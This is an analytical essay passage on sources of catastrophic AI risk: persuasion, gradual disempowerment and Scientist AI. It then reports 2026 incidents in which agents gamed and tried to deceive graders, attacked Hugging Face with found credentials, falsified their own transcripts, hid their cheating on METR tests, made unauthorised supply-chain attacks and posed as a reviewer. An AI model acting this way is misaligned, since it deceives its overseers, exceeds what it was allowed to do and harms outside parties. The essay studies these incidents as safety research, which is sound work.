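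Persuasion is one skill such a group would want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The AI also out-persuaded elite competitive debaters. In a separate test, it persuaded people to give real money to charity.

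The written format may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because they couldn't use tone of voice or physical presence. Changing somebody's view of an issue, or getting a donation, also falls far short of taking over a country. But the result is more worrying because software can hold 10,000 conversations at once.

The comparison shows what the AI's conversations achieved but does not establish whether the AI weighed several replies before sending one. A political campaign could use the AI without knowing whether it did. This makes human use the clearest case for the capability claim. A person compares the outcomes, so removing search from the AI would not remove the danger unless it also removed the AI's skill.

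### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems until people can no longer recover it. They argue that this catastrophe could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

Suppose one company lets software approve its loans because the software makes fewer mistakes, and its competitors follow. Hospitals do the same with schedules, and ministries with draft regulations. If institutions hand over a tenth of the remaining important decisions each year, people still make 35% of them after ten years and 12% after twenty. Each step may look sensible to those who take it. But workers have influence partly because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes, so strikes stop being a threat once machines do most of the work.

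*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, with no single defining event. It describes a path in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Each system in this example could be a fixed policy that handles one kind of case and has no model of society. Much of the remedy would therefore lie in how societies adopt AI systems and provide for people without jobs, rather than in the systems themselves.

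The argument extrapolates from incentives that already exist, so it doesn't depend on speculation about what future systems will want. However, nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a fair objection, because a society with mass unemployment and failing institutions might stop building data centres. People may also notice the decline and vote to reverse it while their votes still count.

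Competition acts partly like a search here. Firms that automate profitably grow and the others shrink, so the economy moves toward whatever makes money. But competition selects among firms only after they have acted, so an economy can drift into a state that nobody predicted or chose, even though every manager plans ahead.

### Scientist AI

If goals make AI dangerous, developers could try to build systems that can predict but have no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

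The system keeps many theories and weights each by how well the evidence supports it. In the standard notation of Bayesian statistics, the probability of answer y to question x, given data D, is:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose engineers ask whether a change to a chemical plant will cause an explosion. One theory, with a weight of 90%, gives a probability of 0.1%, and another, with a weight of 10%, gives 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%. A system that used only the leading theory would report 0.1%, and the engineers might go ahead.

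Bengio and colleagues want people to use Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build superintelligence safely, and as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit people had set. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. Training an agent for reward doesn't give the same assurance, because more computing power may help the agent find a better way to cheat.

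The design would help with some of the routes to catastrophe much more than with others:

| Route | What the design changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Malice learned as a habit | The system learns to explain what villains write, without speaking as one | A real network may only approximate the intended design |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | It answers for an imagined world that its answer cannot affect | Readers in the real world still react |
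| Reproducing a dangerous agent's plans | It presents the plan as a prediction about that agent | The plan may still work if someone carries it out |
| Human use | It can estimate the harm in a request so that a guardrail can refuse | Whoever controls the system can remove the guardrail |
| Gradual loss of influence | Very little | A cheap and reliable researcher would replace more human work |

In the bank example, the system forecasts for an imagined world where nobody sees its answer, which removes the reward for causing a collapse. It would report 30%, the chance of failure in that world. But if that chance were 60%, an honest answer would still start a run on the bank once published. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest using a second instance of the system to withhold answers with unacceptable effects. This instance must predict what would follow from releasing an answer, so its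 decision depends on predicted outcomes. It compares only releasing the answer with withholding it, but even this limited comparison shows how hard it is to leave outcomes out altogether.

Human use is a bigger gap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could ask the system what to do next to achieve a goal, follow its answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop turns a predictor into an agent, and a short program could replace the person. Bengio and colleagues propose further guardrails, secure control of the system and legal restrictions to prevent such use.

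As with the delivery program's exploit, an agent that proposes enough harmful plans will eventually get one past an imperfect guardrail, unless the operator stops it after a few rejections.

Scientist AI remains a research plan, so its safety depends on whether developers can train a large network to behave as the theory requires. Even if they succeed, Scientist AI mainly addresses accidental loss of control to an AI with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe way to get the benefits of AI would also make it easier for countries to agree on limits. Scientist AI could slow the replacement of people only by helping to bring about such an agreement.

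### Does search elsewhere save the claim?

A defender of the search claim can reply that each of these cases involves some search. A training algorithm searched through possible networks and found the malicious one. The intelligence agency's staff compared plans, and competition selected the firms that automated. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a chess network that instantly proposes a move is doing a form of implicit planning.

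If training counts as search, nearly every modern AI system is a product of search. The same kind of algorithm produces translation programs and spam filters, so search would no longer distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one.

Counting people as part of the search has a similar drawback. A burglar compares houses before choosing one, but nobody concludes that search is what makes crowbars dangerous. The reply gives inspectors a reason to examine people, models and software together, as with Drexler's bounded services. But it equally supports controlling access to capable systems, which is the policy that follows from the capability claim.

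Markets fit the definition of runtime search least well. A firm that automates by luck can prosper as much as one that foresaw the benefit, and no part of the market evaluates the consequences for humanity before the next firm automates too. If every process that favours some results over others counts as search, then evolution does too, and it becomes hard to describe a catastrophe that would be evidence against the claim that runtime search is what makes advanced AI dangerous.

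The defender could instead narrow the strong form to cases in which an AI itself takes control against human resistance. This reply is better, because keeping power while people try to take it back seems to require foresight, and the evidence on emergent misalignment doesn't show that a habit would be enough. But the strong form would then be a claim only about AI takeover, not about catastrophic risk from advanced AI in general. It would exclude human use of AI and gradual disempowerment, however likely they are.

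All four routes are compatible with the moderate form, in which search is the largest source of danger but not the only one. To test it, researchers would need to estimate how likely each route is, and none of these studies attempts that.

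## What agents did in tests and on live systems in 2025 and 2026

An agent here is a language model that can run commands on a computer. Records of what agents have done can show whether they find strategies their developers did not foresee, but it is harder to tell why they use them. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent edits the tests so the broken program passes. It may have compared outcomes at runtime and found that editing the tests was the easier way to pass. It may have acted from habit, because outcome-based training had rewarded the same trick before. Or greater ability alone may explain the edit, if earlier models would have done the same but weren't able to.

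These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the agent compared outcomes, its choice should change when its predictions change. If it acted from habit, the behavior should grow more common during training and persist even where it gains the agent nothing. If only ability matters, equally able models should misbehave about equally often.

### The attack on Hugging Face

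In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal service, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time.

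Two accounts appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The other account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

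Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's version has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the right answer to any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer, the program that grades them, to check their transcripts and reject such answers. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

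The attack grew out of this search for a way to deceive the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them, and the next morning agents began extracting data from the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

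Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
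| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mostly an attempt to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents wanted answers.

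The difference between the two motives matters because a stolen solution helps with one task, while knowing how to deceive the scorer would help with all of them. Such knowledge resembles a convergent instrumental goal, as credentials and infrastructure do. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI had already seen parts of the behaviour that led to the attack, though it had not foreseen the attack itself. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the same service since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were doing this, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop.

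### What the agents wrote before they acted

Some chains of thought contain a search over outcomes. One agent considered tampering with the grading of its own task. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%, so it dropped the idea.

Another agent had plenty of computing budget left when other agents asked it to end its run early so that they could learn about the scorer. It weighed their gain against its own chance of passing, which it thought it might already have lost by seeing the answer too soon. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational".

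These passages are good evidence that some agents compared outcomes, but many others joined with little deliberation. Agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers had only a vague hope that old logs would contain something useful. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is a reason for attacking, but it isn't a prediction of what the attack would achieve.

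The agents also hardly ever considered telling a human. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent raised the possibility, and none of those agents acted on it. Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But mostly the agents were choosing among different ways to cheat. If they were searching, something had already narrowed their options.

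### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's review of its training records supports the habit explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the website didn't allow this. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

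OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run behind the research model, agents also probed systems outside the task more often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that this began with training in which agents worked together through an official messaging tool.

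Habit would also explain why agents helped strangers to their own disadvantage. A search that scored only an agent's own result would not select that behavior. Habit explains less well how the agents communicated in July. OpenAI replaced the messaging service on 6 July, erasing the old messages, and two days later agents found a new way to use it. A learned tendency to look for other agents may have prompted the attempt, but the agents still had to solve a new problem.

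The training records have two weaknesses as evidence. Agents became more skilled during the same training, which may explain some of the increase in probing. OpenAI was also examining its own work, and its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

One OpenAI experiment suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation. After the incident, the company measured how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product was less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for research models. Changing a model's instructions doesn't remove its hacking skill. But the result doesn't show whether the break-ins came from search or habit, because instructions can change both the objective of a search and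 which habits a model follows.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. An agent that reasons more may compare more plans, but it also has more time to fail at an impossible task and come across the board.

Ability clearly affected how much damage the agents did. Less skilled agents with the same aims might never have got into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

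### Reading the transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified part of its own record by making it look as though it had run one command when something else had happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. The falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

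The agents showed no sign of falsifying their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. This makes the chains more believable than ones written for a reader. But written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does, as Gemma's answers to moral dilemmas showed.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them themselves. They gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies by the copies but aren't confident that they would have noticed them.

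The choice of transcripts further limits the conclusions. Most came from a search for agents that had used the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were 6% of them. Transcripts of those 1,200 can't show what the other agents did when they met an impossible task, or whether the others compared outcomes any less.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that air crash investigators have.

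### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Shortly before the attack, METR had found a lot of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol while trying to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks.

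The cheating made the time horizon almost impossible to measure. R&D World gives the results of three ways of treating it:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs throws away data from some of the most informative tasks.

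Transformer also notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result. If METR tested both models with the same software, Sol cheated more than a model with a similar score, which would suggest that ability alone does not explain the cheating. But Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting those as failures would then understate its ability, and the two models would not be equally capable. Any comparison of misconduct at equal capability has this problem, because misconduct distorts the measurement of capability.

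Training that rewards tricks is a likely cause of the cheating, and OpenAI acknowledges that all current frontier language models exploit their rewards to some extent. Hiding it looks more like foresight, because concealment makes sense only if somebody might check. But training could also teach concealment as a habit if it rewarded hidden cheating more often than obvious cheating. A high rate of cheating does not by itself show that Sol compared outcomes. Such a comparison might appear in its raw chains of thought, which METR had access to.

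### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, on 28 September. The test used simulations to examine supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Astra's higher frequency may reflect greater skill, greater willingness to attack, or both, because skill affects how far an attempt gets. Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 90% of its attempts and the other in 30%. The first would complete attacks in 27% of runs and the second in 9%, though they were equally willing. To separate willingness from skill, we would need to know how often each model tried and failed.

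Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that, in independent tests, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it. The requests suggest that Astra had information about what its operators might want but did not always act on it. They do not show whether Astra compared the results of waiting with those of continuing.

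Socket also points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out these findings and presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. The card also discusses cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better or worse on a live system.

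Agents have also gone outside their task on the real internet during AISI's tests. In an exercise that became public in the summer of 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with live internet access and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. The software developer Simon Willison says most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to insert a harmful change into a public software project and used a second agent to pose as a reviewer.

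### Engineering failures

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and removed the classifiers. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective and explored unexpected routes. Both accounts can be right, because the test setup determined what the agents could reach but did not include an instruction to invent a reviewer.

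Several accounts of the Hugging Face attack likewise focus on OpenAI's mistakes. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the company could have prevented the damage without knowing whether search, habit or skill led to the attack.

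Nobody acted on the alarm, which explains why the attack continued but not why it started. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, where alignment means how well its models' behaviour matched what the company wanted.

A stronger criticism is that agents given impossible tasks could succeed only by cheating, as in the chess experiments, so their rate of misconduct is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. The rate may still be relevant to difficult projects, because an agent working for days on a real problem will sometimes reach a dead end that nobody planned.

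A commenter on investigator Ajeya Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The commenter offers this as a simpler explanation, but it is close to the argument for convergent instrumental goals. Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot.

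AISI has since changed how it runs its tests, and on 1 October it described the new security measures and the work that remained. Safer tests will reduce the risk to outsiders but won't show what caused the earlier behaviour.

None of these cases includes an equally capable system that does not search. They also became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents with similar skills and opportunities behave well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, work that could take weeks or months. OpenAI has kept versions of the research model in restricted storage. Investigators could rerun the impossible tasks on these versions in a sealed simulation to find out when in training the behaviour appeared.
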